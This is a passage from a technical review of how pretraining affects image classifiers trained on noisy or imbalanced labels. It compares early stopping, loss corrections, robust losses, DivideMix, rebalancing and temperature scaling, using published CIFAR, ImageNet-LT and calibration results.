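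Li and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer and tightly clustered images, with each cluster belonging to one class. Gradient descent fits the correct labels first, while the weights are still near their starting values. To fit a wrong label, the network must give very different outputs for two nearly identical images. If the labels differ by δ and the images by a distance ε, the weights must move at least roughly in proportion to δ/ε, which takes many more steps when ε is small. The proof covers only a limited share of wrong labels, on the order of 1/K for K classes, and early stopping did much better on MNIST than the theory guarantees.

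*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) lists CIFAR results that can serve as an early-stopping control. These results, taken from an earlier paper, are the highest accuracies that a network trained from scratch reached at any point in training. Choosing the best epoch in hindsight helps the network more than any real stopping rule could.

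The estimates below approximately convert these results to the 2019 study's area score, where lower is better. They interpolate linearly between the published noise levels and assume chance performance when every label is random. They also assume error rates of 4% on clean CIFAR-10 and 19% on clean CIFAR-100, the same as for the larger network in the 2019 adversarial experiment.

| Training | CIFAR-10 (area, %) | CIFAR-100 (area, %) |
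|---|---|---|
| From scratch, full schedule (2019) | 28.7 | 55.4 |
| From scratch, best epoch | about 28 | about 57 |
| From scratch, early-learning regularisation | about 21 | about 45 |
| Pretrained, short schedule (2019) | 15.9 | 39.1 |

The 2019 baseline did about as well as a network stopped at its best epoch. The networks and settings differ, so a gap of a point or two means little, but the pretrained networks beat the best-epoch results by about 12 and 18 points. The baseline may have done this well because it had not memorised very much. Hendrycks and colleagues demonstrated memorisation in a longer run, where the last cut in learning rate came at epoch 160, while the comparison was limited to 100 epochs. The unequal schedules were a flaw in the design, but they probably explain only a small part of the label-noise gain.

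Early stopping has a cost of its own, because the network also stops learning from the correct labels. Early-learning regularisation, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, avoids this. For each training image, it keeps a running average t of the network's past predictions p and adds a term to the usual loss:

loss = cross-entropy + (λ/n) × Σ log(1 − p·t),

where n is the number of images, λ sets the strength of the term, and p·t is large when the current and past predictions confidently agree. Suppose a network has learned to recognise cats and meets a cat labelled "ship". The usual loss pushes its prediction towards "ship", while the added term pulls it back towards "cat". The term also helps with correctly labelled images. Once the network fits those well, their corrections under the usual loss almost vanish and the wrong labels start to dominate training. The added term keeps the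 correct labels influential.

With 80% label noise on CIFAR-10, preventing memorisation raised the accuracy of a ResNet-34 trained from scratch from 53.8% to 73.9%. Across all noise levels, it lowered the estimated area by about 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14 on CIFAR-100, compared with ordinary training of the same network. Pretraining lowered it by 13 and 16 points in the 2019 study. Preventing memorisation can therefore provide much of the benefit of pretraining, as long as the network can still learn from the correct labels.

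Results with in-domain pretraining also suggest that early stopping is not enough when label noise is severe. In *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness against Label Noise*, Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022) pretrained a small ResNet-32 on CIFAR's own images with SimCLR, then fine-tuned all its weights on noisy labels. With 80% noise, it reached 72.0% on CIFAR-10 and 36.7% on CIFAR-100. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, a much larger network trained from scratch reached 62.9% and 19.9% at its best epoch. With 20% noise, the pretrained network led by only 2.0 and 1.5 points, so ideal early stopping would have recovered most of the benefit there.

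### Extra images, extra passes and altered views

In the experiments of Szczecina and colleagues, in-domain pretraining greatly improved accuracy on noisy labels without adding images, so the gain does not require outside data. Outside data can still help, since ImageNet weights did better than in-domain pretraining on clean labels and on a very small dataset.

The pretrained network also received more training in total. A hundred epochs of in-domain pretraining on CIFAR took about four hours, while the ten epochs on noisy labels took about ten minutes. Szczecina and colleagues argue that longer training alone does not explain the gain. Their 100-epoch experiment supports this, because the network trained from scratch became less accurate when it spent the extra time on noisy labels. The experiment does not show the effect of extra training without those labels, other than pretraining itself.

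The two methods also altered the training images differently. Supervised training used only random crops and horizontal flips, while SimCLR also distorted colours, removed colour and blurred the images. SimCLR trains the network to match these altered views, so the network learns that changes in colour or sharpness usually leave the subject the same. This knowledge is useful for the task, but it comes from the researchers' choice of alterations, not from additional images. Training from scratch with the same alterations would show how much they contribute.

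In-domain pretraining is a weaker test for problems other than label noise, because it cannot add pictures of a rare class or teach the network about objects missing from the target data. Outside data could matter much more for those problems than for label noise.

### Why good features slow memorisation

The effect of better features is easiest to calculate for a linear probe, because its features do not change during training. Let F be a matrix with a row for each training image and a column for each feature. A singular value decomposition breaks F into separate directions, each of which is a pattern across the training images. The singular value σ of a direction measures how strongly the features vary along it.

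Suppose the probe starts at zero and learns by gradient descent on the squared error. After t steps with step size η, it has fitted this fraction of the labels' pattern along a direction:

fraction fitted = 1 − (1 − ησ²)ᵗ.

With a step size of 0.5, the probe fits 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%, of the pattern along a direction with a squared singular value of 1 in 10 steps. Along a direction with a squared singular value of 0.01, it fits 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or 4.9%, in 10 steps and 99.3% in 1,000.

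This slows memorisation if the correct labels lie mostly along large directions and the errors along small ones. Good features make this likely because they are similar for images of the same class, which share a correct label, so a few large directions can describe the correct labels. Random errors are unrelated to the features, so they spread over every direction. With 1,000 images and ten large directions, about 1% of the errors' squared size would lie in the large directions on average. A short training run would therefore learn the classes without fitting most of the errors.

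Xue and colleagues proved that contrastive pretraining produces features of this kind under certain conditions. They divide each class into sub-classes, such as apples and oranges within fruit. Altered views within a sub-class must closely resemble each other, and views from different sub-classes must rarely look alike. The features then have one large singular value per sub-class and small values otherwise, and the correct labels align well with the directions that have large singular values.

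In the ideal case, where sub-classes are equally large and wrong labels are spread evenly over the other classes, a linear probe recovers every correct label as long as fewer than (K − 1)/K of the labels are wrong, where K is the number of classes. For ten classes, the limit is 90%. At that limit, the correct label is no more common than any other, so the probe can't tell which label is correct.

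Unequal sub-classes lower the guaranteed limit to

(K − 1) / (K + r − 1),

where r is the size of the largest sub-class divided by the size of the smallest. With ten classes and a 20-fold difference in size, it falls from 90% to 9/29, or 31%. A probe may do better than the guarantee, but the formula suggests that label noise and class imbalance are harder to handle together than separately.

The theorem applies only to a linear probe, whereas the 2019 study trained all the weights. For full fine-tuning, the relevant matrix is the Jacobian, which measures how much a small change in each weight changes each output. Early in training, while the weights have moved little, its singular directions play much the same role as those of the features do for a linear probe.

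Xue and colleagues calculated the Jacobian of a ResNet-32 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with and without pretraining. Pretraining hardly improved the alignment between the correct labels and the large directions. It mainly made the small singular values much smaller. In the formula above, reducing a squared singular value from 0.01 to 0.001 means the network needs about ten times as many steps to memorise the same share of errors. When 80% of the labels were wrong, the pretrained network did take much longer to fit them.

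Networks with random weights already have some of this structure. Li and colleagues examined a ResNet-20 on 10,000 images of aeroplanes and cars, and found only 10 to 20 singular values above a tenth of the largest. The distribution was similar before and after training. This helps explain why early stopping works even without pretraining. Pretraining seems to widen the existing gap between directions with large and small singular values, which gives the network more time to learn before it memorises.

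The theory explains the early advantage of in-domain contrastive pretraining well, but it explains the 2019 results less directly, because Hendrycks and colleagues pretrained on labelled ImageNet images, a case the theorem does not cover. The approximation also becomes less reliable as the weights move away from their starting point. A pretrained network will still memorise wrong labels if it trains for long enough.

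### Starting confidence

Pretraining could also improve calibration without teaching a network anything about real images. *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration* (Cheon and Paik, 2024) reports that networks with random weights are far too confident before any training. An untrained classifier with ten equally common classes should be about 10% confident, since it can only guess. But random weights produce unequal scores. If one class scores 2 and the other nine score 0, the softmax function gives the first class 45% confidence.

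In *Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, Cheon and Paik (2026) propose a warm-up in which the network trains briefly on random noise before training on real data. If the noise images and their labels are both random, no class is more likely than another, so giving every class the same probability minimizes the average loss. The network therefore learns to give low-confidence predictions when it has no information.

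KAIST's April 2026 announcement, *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure” … Reducing Overconfidence and Improving Reliability*, reports that warming up a network on random noise reduces overconfidence and helps the network recognise unfamiliar inputs. Random noise contains no animals, edges or textures to learn, so this is evidence that part of a calibration gain can come from the network's initial weights alone.

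But noise pretraining may change more than confidence. *Target noise* (2026) describes a related method that trains an image-producing network to output random noise before it learns its real task. This changed the network's neural tangent kernel, the matrix product of the Jacobian and its transpose. The network learns fastest along the main directions of this matrix. If Cheon and Paik's warm-up changes the kernel in a similar way, their results would not completely isolate the effect of starting confidence.

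It is also unclear whether starting confidence contributed to the 2019 gains. A fine-tuned network usually has a new head with random weights, so it could start out as overconfident as a network trained from scratch. A simple test would be to measure both networks' average confidence before the first training step.

Starting confidence and training length may have quite different effects when the labels are noisy. *ProSelfLC* (2022) found that networks trained on noisy labels had much lower confidence than accuracy before they began to fit the errors. The corruption formula shows why this can happen. At s = 0.8 on CIFAR-10, a picture of a cat has the label "cat" 28% of the time. A network that learns these probabilities perfectly will correctly identify every cat, but with only 28% confidence.

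Stopping early can therefore improve accuracy on noisy data while leaving confidence much too low. The 2019 calibration experiments used clean labels. Long training on clean labels tends to cause overconfidence, so a short schedule should help. These results may not carry over to a pretrained network fine-tuned briefly on noisy labels.

### How fine-tuning can undo the gains

Pretrained features help only as long as fine-tuning preserves them. Kumar and colleagues found that a new, randomly initialized head can distort these features by causing large updates early in fine-tuning.

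Their solution is to train only the head on frozen features first, as in a linear probe, and then train the whole network. Since the head already works reasonably well by then, the features need smaller corrections. Across their ten pairs of datasets, this raised accuracy over ordinary full fine-tuning by about 1 point on familiar kinds of images and 10 points on shifted ones.

Wrong labels can also damage features. Szczecina and colleagues used a silhouette score to measure how well the CIFAR-10 classes formed separate clusters after fine-tuning. The score is higher when images lie close to others in their class and far from those in the nearest other class. Raising the share of wrong labels from zero to 60% lowered the score from 0.365 to 0.134 for networks that started from ImageNet weights, from 0.327 to 0.265 for those with in-domain pretraining, and from 0.214 to 0.076 for those trained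 from scratch.

In-domain features therefore survived noisy training much better than ImageNet features. This fits the accuracy results, although the ImageNet score at 60% noise varied a lot between runs. Szczecina and colleagues also calculated the scores from a two-dimensional map of the features, and such maps can distort distances. They trained with Adam, a relatively aggressive optimiser, so gentler fine-tuning might have preserved more of the ImageNet features.

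In 2025, Shi and colleagues found similar damage in very rare classes, on which CLIP was less accurate after full fine-tuning than before. Their experiments and those of Kumar and colleagues used different kinds of data and different measures, but both suggest that large changes to pretrained weights can harm features for which the new training data provide little guidance.

Fine-tuning can improve a model's ranking of its errors while worsening its calibration. Tolloso and colleagues found this in atomistic models tested on unfamiliar molecules and arrangements. After the first epoch, the pretrained models ranked their errors better than those trained from scratch, and their ranking continued to improve before levelling off.

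The advantage in ranking appeared immediately, which suggests that it came from what the models had already learned. The later loss of calibration depended much more on how long they were trained. Tolloso and colleagues recommend checking accuracy, ranking and calibration together when deciding when to stop training, since the point with the lowest prediction error may not have the best uncertainty estimates.

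### Extrapolation and biased data

Pretraining cannot correct every problem in the target data, even if fine-tuning preserves the features. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Madry (2024) distinguish two reasons a network may fail on new data: it may extrapolate poorly to inputs unlike those it trained on, or it may have learned a bias in its training data. They conclude that, as a rule of thumb, pretraining helps with extrapolation but not with bias.

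Suppose a hospital trains a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Most of its pneumonia patients were too ill to leave their beds, so staff used a portable scanner that prints a small marker on each image. The marker predicts the label, so the network can learn to rely on it. A pretrained network can learn this too, because relying on the marker also lowers its loss. But if the hospital later buys a scanner that produces images with different contrast, pretraining on varied images could help the network stay accurate.

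A linear classifier shows the reason for the difference. Each step of gradient descent changes its weights by a combination of the training inputs, so the weights keep their pretrained values in any direction absent from those inputs. The weights in those directions affect only inputs unlike the training data, so the starting point determines how the classifier extrapolates. In the directions that the training data cover, full training leads to the same solution from any starting point if the loss has a single minimum there, and that solution includes any bias in the data.

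Real networks are not linear, and people often stop fine-tuning well before it reaches a minimum, so the starting weights can still influence how strongly the network relies on a biased cue. The rule is also harder to apply in practice because a new dataset can differ from the old one in both ways.

The distinction nevertheless fits several earlier results. On familiar horses, Mathis and colleagues' networks performed equally well with and without pretraining, but the pretrained ones usually did better on new horses. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* found that pretraining did not consistently narrow the gaps between subgroups.

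Pretraining helped less with human labelling errors than with random ones, possibly in part because human errors can be systematic. A network can learn the correct pattern despite random errors, but if annotators regularly label wolves as dogs, a network that learns the target data well will learn that error too.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also report that a very small dataset without the bias can be better for fine-tuning than a large, varied one with it. A pretrained network may already be able to handle the variety, so it mainly needs to learn from the small dataset which differences matter. In the hospital example, a few carefully chosen X-rays without markers could be more useful than thousands of ordinary ones.

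### Which causes fit each problem

Better features are the best-supported explanation for the gains with random label noise. The gains remained without outside images and when both networks trained for the same number of epochs. The theory of singular directions also explains why the gains are larger when more labels are wrong. Short training preserves the advantage because it ends before the network memorises many wrong labels.

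It is not yet clear whether pretraining helps with rare classes because it gives the network better features or because it adds more data. The 2019 networks trained from scratch had few images of any kind, while the pretrained ones also had over a million from ImageNet. Pretraining without labels on only the imbalanced CIFAR images would test whether the network needs the additional images or can learn good enough features from those it has. The reasoning of Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggests that pretraining alone will not remove the preference for common classes, because the unequal class sizes are a bias in the target data.

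Shorter training probably explains much of the improvement in calibration. Confidence tends to grow with long training, and in 2019 the gain on CIFAR-10 was nearly the same whether the pretraining images showed objects or scenes. Higher accuracy probably contributed too. The experiments with random noise make it plausible that a network's confidence at the start of training also matters, but nobody has shown that it affected calibration in the 2019 networks.

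Features matter most for recognising unfamiliar inputs, especially those that closely resemble familiar ones. Barkley and colleagues got good results from frozen networks, so neither a short fine-tuning schedule nor the confidence of a new head can explain those results. Outside data probably matters too, but it overlaps with the "unfamiliar" test objects, so its contribution is hard to measure.

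## Combining pretraining with task-specific methods

Pretraining can be combined with methods designed for a specific problem, such as a loss designed for noisy labels or rebalancing for rare classes. The gains may add up, the method may be redundant because pretraining already provides the same benefit, or the method may do harm. To distinguish these outcomes, a study has to compare the pretrained network with and without the method. A large gain from adding pretraining to a method doesn't show that the method helps, since the pretrained network might have done just as well alone.

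### Correcting the loss for wrong labels

Forward correction works in two stages. It first trains a network on the noisy labels and uses its predictions to estimate the corruption matrix C, which gives the probability of each label for each true class. It then trains a second network to predict the true class, but compares its predictions with the noisy labels only after passing them through the estimate Ĉ:

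predicted probability of label j = Σ p_i × Ĉ_ij, summed over the classes i,

where p_i is the network's probability for true class i. Suppose the network is certain that a picture shows a cat, and Ĉ gives cats an 8% chance of being labelled "ship". If the label is indeed "ship", the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.5. Under the ordinary loss, a network that gave "ship" a probability of 0.1% would have a loss of 6.9. The correction therefore reduces the pressure to memorise the error.

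Forward correction estimates C from the images that the network assigns most confidently to each class. Gold Loss Correction (GLC) instead uses a small set of images with trusted labels. It estimates each row of C by averaging the network's predictions over the trusted images of one class. It also trains on the trusted labels directly.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested both methods with and without pretraining. The table gives the area under the error curve in per cent, where lower is better.

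| Dataset and start | No correction | Forward correction | GLC, 5% trusted | GLC, 10% trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 28.7 | 25.5 | 14.0 | 11.5 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 15.9 | 15.7 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-100, from scratch | 55.4 | 52.6 | 46.8 | 38.9 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained | 39.1 | 42.8 | 33.7 | 28.4 |

Forward correction helped networks trained from scratch on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. After pretraining, it was redundant on CIFAR-10 and harmful on CIFAR-100, where it raised the area by 3.7 points. GLC helped by about the same proportion with or without pretraining. With 5% trusted labels, it cut the area by 51% from scratch and 55% after pretraining on CIFAR-10, and by 16% and 14% on CIFAR-100. On both datasets, a pretrained network with 5% trusted labels beat a network trained from scratch with 10%.

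The redundancy on CIFAR-10 makes sense because the label errors are spread evenly over the classes. The true class is still the most likely label, so a network that learns the noisy probabilities exactly predicts it. The correction mainly helps a network that has begun to memorise individual errors, and a pretrained network has probably memorised few after only ten epochs of fine-tuning.

GLC's trusted labels can help even if it estimates C poorly. When every noisy label is random, a network without trusted labels can only guess, which adds 4.5 points to the area under its error curve on CIFAR-10. With 5% trusted labels, GLC has 2,500 correctly labelled images, which may be enough to fine-tune a pretrained network. If these images lowered the error at that noise level from 90% to 20%, they would account for 3.5 of the 8.7 points by which GLC reduced the pretrained network's area. Hendrycks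 and colleagues did not include a comparison with fine-tuning on the trusted images alone, which would show how much the correction itself contributes.

### Why an estimated matrix can do harm

An error in Ĉ can cause the network to learn the wrong classes. If Ĉ greatly overestimates how often dogs are labelled "cat", the loss barely penalises the network for classifying a correctly labelled cat as a dog.

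Such errors are more likely with many classes. The matrix has 100 entries for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for CIFAR-100. When 90% of CIFAR-100's labels are random draws, each wrong label appears on about 4.5 of a class's 500 images on average, with a standard deviation of 2.1. Even someone who knew every true class and counted the labels would misjudge many entries by almost half. Forward correction estimates the matrix from a network's predictions, so its errors may be larger.

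Hendrycks and colleagues also fine-tuned the corrected networks at a learning rate of 0.01, ten times the rate they used without correction, because the corrections made training less stable at low rates. The higher rate may explain part of the harm on CIFAR-100, since it can do more damage to pretrained features. GLC still helped at this rate, but it had correct labels to learn from.

Correction matters more when the errors are systematic. In *Contrastive Learning Improves Model Robustness Under Label Noise*, Ghosh and Lan (2021) report results on a version of CIFAR-100 in which 40% of the images are mislabeled as a particular class similar to their own. A network trained from scratch reached 42.7% accuracy with the ordinary loss and 70.8% with Forward correction. But Xue and colleagues report only 42.3% for Forward correction at the same noise rate. The higher figure probably comes from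 a version that was given the true matrix C, since its accuracy was barely lower than the 71.1% it reached at 20% noise. If so, Forward correction greatly improved accuracy when C was known but had almost no benefit when C had to be estimated.

### Robust losses after contrastive pretraining

Ghosh and Lan asked whether robust methods fail under heavy label noise because of the wrong labels themselves or because the network has too few correct labels to learn good features. To separate the two explanations, they gave a ResNet-50 good features by pretraining it, either with SimCLR on the target task's images or with supervised learning on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. They then fine-tuned all its weights for 120 epochs with one of three methods.

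Besides ordinary cross-entropy, they used the generalised cross-entropy loss,

L_q = (1 − p_y^q) / q,

where p_y is the network's probability for the given label. As q approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. At q = 1, it is 1 − p_y, which can never exceed 1, so a single wrong label has limited influence, but networks are hard to train with it. Ghosh and Lan used values of 0.5 and 0.66. The third method, Meta-Weight Network (MWNet), learns how much weight to give each training image according to its loss. It chooses the weights that work best on 1,000 correctly labelled images.

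The table shows accuracy on clean test images. "Random" noise replaces the stated share of labels with ones drawn at random from all classes, so some stay correct by chance. "Systematic" noise gives 40% of the images the label of a particular similar class.

| Start and method | CIFAR-10, 20% random | CIFAR-10, 95% random | CIFAR-100, 20% random | CIFAR-100, 95% random | CIFAR-100, 40% systematic |
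|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, cross-entropy | 92.4% | 39.1% | 70.3% | 20.6% | 52.4% |
| ImageNet, L_q | 94.1% | 73.1% | 77.2% | 44.3% | 59.3% |
| ImageNet, MWNet | 97.3% | 85.3% | 82.9% | 44.6% | 72.9% |
| SimCLR, cross-entropy | 93.3% | 66.1% | 72.0% | 39.6% | 54.3% |
| SimCLR, L_q | 94.0% | 83.8% | 73.3% | 45.7% | 59.3% |
| SimCLR, MWNet | 93.9% | 87.2% | 73.2% | 44.9% | 64.9% |

With 20% random label noise, robust methods added little to SimCLR pretraining. With 95% noise, they added 18 to 21 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 5 to 6 on CIFAR-100. At the same noise rate, MWNet trained from scratch reached only 18.5% on CIFAR-10 and 3.1% on CIFAR-100, though with a different network. The good features from pretraining seem to have allowed MWNet to distinguish useful labels from wrong ones.

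Forward correction did not help in 2019, but robust losses may have helped here because fine-tuning lasted 120 epochs, 12 times as long. That gives even a pretrained network time to memorise errors, so a method that slows memorisation can help more. MWNet's reweighting may also help for reasons unrelated to noise, because with ImageNet weights and 20% noise it reached 97.3% on CIFAR-10, slightly above the 96.5% that cross-entropy reached on clean labels.

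These results also help to explain why ImageNet weights added only 6.4 points at 80% noise in Szczecina and colleagues' experiments, where a mismatch in image size or architecture may have weakened them. Ghosh and Lan matched both the image size and the first layer between pretraining and fine-tuning. With 90% random noise on CIFAR-10, which leaves 81% of the labels wrong, their ImageNet weights reached 62.7% accuracy with cross-entropy, 20 points more than a smaller network trained from scratch. But SimCLR reached 82.9% in their test, so in-domain pretraining kept a large advantage even without the mismatch.

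Pretraining alone is less effective against systematic errors. SimCLR pretraining with cross-entropy reached 54.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Training from scratch with early-learning regularisation, which pulls the network's predictions towards its earlier ones, reached 73.7%.

After SimCLR pretraining, the choice of loss made no practical difference on Clothing-1M, a dataset with naturally noisy labels. Cross-entropy reached 73.3% accuracy, and the two robust losses reached 73.4%. DivideMix, a more elaborate method, reached 74.8% starting from ImageNet weights.

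### When the network is too small

Xue and colleagues combined SimCLR pretraining with Mixup, Crust and early-learning regularisation. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels, which makes individual labels harder to memorise. Crust selects images that affect the weights in similar ways, because correctly labelled images of a class tend to push the weights in the same direction.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 80% noise, from scratch | CIFAR-10, 80% noise, pretrained | CIFAR-100, 80% noise, from scratch | CIFAR-100, 80% noise, pretrained |
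|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 72.0% | – | 36.7% |
| Crust | 33.8% | 77.9% | 18.5% | 34.8% |
| Mixup | 40.7% | 74.8% | 15.1% | 30.3% |
| Early-learning regularisation | 69.5% | 77.7% | 23.4% | 35.9% |

Adding pretraining to the task-specific methods raised accuracy by 8 to 44 points on CIFAR-10 and by 12 to 16 points on CIFAR-100. Adding the methods to pretraining raised accuracy by only 3 to 6 points on CIFAR-10 and lowered it on CIFAR-100, by less than a point for early-learning regularisation and by 6.4 points for Mixup.

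The network's small size may explain why Mixup harmed it. Xue and colleagues used a ResNet-32, which may have too little capacity for 100 classes even without a method that makes training harder. A pretrained ResNet-34, which has 46 times as many weights despite its similar name, reached 69.4% accuracy with Mixup under the same noise. Xue and colleagues do not give its accuracy without Mixup, so Mixup may have harmed the larger network too.

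Early-learning regularisation clearly improved on pretraining alone when the label errors were less random. With 40% systematic label noise on CIFAR-100, it raised the pretrained network's accuracy from 52.4% to 63.6%. On 66,000 images from Google's image search, with 50 classes and naturally occurring label errors, it raised the pretrained network's accuracy from 71.8% to 79.5%. A network trained from scratch with the method reached 76.3% on these images, which was better than pretraining alone but worse than the combination.

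### Pretraining before DivideMix

Some methods need a reasonably good network before they can start. *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) treats noisily labelled data as partly labelled data. It fits a mixture of two distributions to the training images' losses and treats the images in the low-loss group as correctly labelled. It discards the labels of the other images but still trains on them, using the networks' own predictions as substitute labels. It trains two networks side by side, and each uses the other's division of the data to avoid reinforcing its own mistakes.

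The losses are informative only if the network has learned something about the classes but has not yet memorised the errors. DivideMix therefore begins with a short warm-up on all noisy labels. According to *Combining Self-Supervised and Supervised Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020), the network can easily overfit during this warm-up when noise is extreme. If it memorises errors, it gives wrong labels a low loss, and DivideMix groups them with the correct ones.

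Self-supervised pretraining addresses this weakness by providing features before the network uses any labels. In *Contrast to Divide*, Zheltonozhskii and colleagues (2022) added contrastive pretraining before the warm-up. Xue and colleagues report that this greatly improved both DivideMix and early-learning regularisation. ImageNet weights may be less suitable. *Combining Self-Supervised and Supervised Learning with Noisy Labels* found ImageNet features inadequate for separating right labels from wrong ones when the target images differ from ImageNet's.

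*Friends and Foes in Learning from Noisy Labels* (2021) recommends pretraining the two networks separately, since two copies of the same pretrained network would tend to make the same mistakes and could not correct each other. It also found that freezing the pretrained weights during warm-up helped.

In Ghosh and Lan's results, DivideMix had the most room to improve at 90% random noise. With 80% noise, DivideMix from scratch reached 93.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.8% for SimCLR pretraining and cross-entropy. With 90% noise, DivideMix fell to 76.0%, while the pretrained network still reached 82.9%. On CIFAR-100, the same increase in noise reduced DivideMix's accuracy from 60.2% to 31.5%, and the pretrained network's only from 59.8% to 52.1%. The networks had different architectures, but one would expect such a sudden drop if DivideMix's warm-up had failed.

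### Rebalancing a pretrained network

In 2019, Hendrycks and colleagues compared pretraining with rebalancing methods but did not combine them. Shi and colleagues provide part of the missing comparison. They applied lightweight fine-tuning to CLIP with several losses, keeping everything else the same. The class-balanced loss gives images of rare classes more weight. LDAM requires the network to separate rare classes from the others by a wider margin. Logit adjustment, the correction for unequal class sizes, uses this loss:

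loss = −log [ exp(z_y + log π_y) / Σ exp(z_k + log π_k) ],

where z_k is the score for class k, π_k is its share of the training data and y is the correct class.

| CLIP | ImageNet-LT, all | Head | Tail | Places-LT, all | Head | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 67.9% | 69.0% | 67.2% | 39.9% | 37.5% | 45.9% |
| Cross-entropy | 72.1% | 86.0% | 43.3% | 41.8% | 56.3% | 24.8% |
| LDAM | 70.0% | 86.1% | 35.0% | 40.5% | 56.7% | 20.8% |
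| Class-balanced | 76.8% | 82.2% | 63.5% | 50.0% | 52.0% | 43.0% |
| Logit adjustment | 78.3% | 81.0% | 73.4% | 52.1% | 51.5% | 51.7% |

Lightweight fine-tuning alone did not protect rare classes. With cross-entropy, tail accuracy fell more than 20 points below that of untuned CLIP on both datasets. With logit adjustment, it rose to about 6 points above untuned CLIP. Logit adjustment alone was not enough either, since full fine-tuning with the same loss still left tail accuracy below that of untuned CLIP. Both methods were needed because lightweight fine-tuning keeps the features of rare classes usable, while logit adjustment removes the final layer's bias toward common classes.

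A method designed for rare classes can also harm a pretrained network. LDAM lowered tail accuracy on these two datasets, although it raised overall accuracy on iNaturalist from 74.7% to 76.3%, compared with 80.5% for logit adjustment.

Logit adjustment also lowered head accuracy by about 5 points on each dataset in the table, a loss that balanced test sets make look small. If the images people submit to the classifier are as imbalanced as the training data, most will show common classes, and cross-entropy may give more right answers overall. Logit adjustment is the better choice when every class matters equally.

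These results do not show whether rebalancing helps a pretrained network more than one trained from scratch, because Shi and colleagues did not train networks from random weights with the same set of losses. Cost-sensitive weighting raised tail accuracy by about 20 points in their experiments, whereas in the 2019 work it lowered error by about 2 points at most in the published extremes. Better features could explain the difference, because reweighting has little effect on a network that has already memorised its rare images. But the imbalance was also much stronger, at 256 to 1 on ImageNet-LT compared with 20 to 1 in the 2019 work.

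Pretraining also makes some new methods possible. Shi and colleagues used CLIP's text encoder to turn a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" into starting weights for each class in the final layer. On ImageNet-LT, tail accuracy was 73.4% with this method, compared with 64.4% with random starting weights and 69.4% with weights based on the average features of each class's training images. The average is unreliable for a class with only five photographs, but the class's name is as informative as that of a common class. A network without image-text pretraining has no comparable way to use names.

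### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all of a trained network's scores by one number, T, before the softmax function:

p_k = exp(z_k/T) / Σ exp(z_j/T).

With T = 2, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and confidence in the top class falls from 67% to 51%. A value below 1 raises confidence. Researchers usually choose the T that gives the lowest loss on labelled images kept out of training.

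Temperature scaling may make pretraining's calibration advantage redundant, as it would if both removed the same overconfidence. On Tiny ImageNet, Hendrycks and colleagues found that scaling lowered a pretrained network's RMS calibration error from 4.15 to 3.55 points, so it improved calibration beyond pretraining alone. The improvement is hard to interpret, because chance alone would produce an error of about 3.6 points with bins of 100 predictions and 85% accuracy.

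More importantly, Hendrycks and colleagues do not report the from-scratch network's calibration error after temperature scaling in the paper or its supplement. Its error before scaling was 8.5 points. If scaling also brought it down to about 3.5, pretraining would offer no calibration benefit beyond what fitting a single number provides. They argue that pretraining is preferable because temperature scaling takes a lot of computation and needs additional data. Scaling did require them to hold out 10% of the training set, but the computation argument is weak because fitting one number takes far less computation than pretraining.

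Hekler and colleagues come closer to the missing comparison. They fitted temperatures on a tenth of ImageNet's validation images and tested on the rest. Temperature scaling lowered ConvNeXt's expected calibration error (ECE) from 9.4 to 1.6 points and the older Vision Transformer's from 3.8 to 2.1. After scaling, the newer, heavily pretrained models were about as well calibrated as the older ones. Calibration before scaling is therefore a poor guide to which model will be better calibrated afterward.

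The older models included a ResNet-50 and a Swin Transformer trained only on ImageNet, but they do not provide a clean comparison because they differ from the pretrained models in architecture and training recipe. Scaling also had almost no effect on the Swin Transformer. A fair test would be to train one architecture with and without pretraining, scale both versions on the same held-out images, and compare them on ordinary and altered test images.

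### Scaling on altered images

A temperature that suits ordinary photographs can be wrong for other images. In tests by Hekler and colleagues, such a temperature raised the ECE of EVA, another heavily pretrained model, by 1.8 and 3.4 points compared with no scaling on images with the two most severe levels of artificial corruption. It also worsened EVA's calibration on the newer photographs of ImageNet-V2. ConvNeXt's calibration still improved on ImageNet-V2 but worsened on the difficult images of ImageNet-A.

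The harm occurs because the newer models are underconfident. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a model's confidence is 9 points below its accuracy on ordinary photographs but only 2 points below on damaged ones. Scaling closes the first gap by raising confidence. If confidence on damaged images also rises by 9 points, it ends up 7 points above accuracy there, because scaling has removed the underconfidence that happened to offset the model's loss of accuracy.

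The ResNet and the Vision Transformer improved with scaling on both sets of natural photographs, though less on ImageNet-A. The newer models still had a lower ECE than the older ones after scaling, including under severe changes. This suggests that something in how the newer models were built or trained improves calibration in a way that scaling cannot. Pretraining is one possible explanation, but the Vision Transformer also had large-scale pretraining and was in the group that did worse.

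More flexible corrections, such as isotonic regression and splines, did not solve the problem. These methods can adjust each confidence level separately, and they worked better than temperature scaling on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but their lead shrank and sometimes disappeared as damage became more severe. On the four medical collections, temperature scaling and a variant of it were the most reliable methods, although they helped less with breast, chest and retinal images than with skin photographs.

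### Showing a detector examples of unfamiliar inputs

Outlier exposure trains a detector on examples of what it should reject. In the original version, which Hendrycks and others introduced in 2018, a classifier learns to give all its classes equal probability on a large collection of unrelated inputs.

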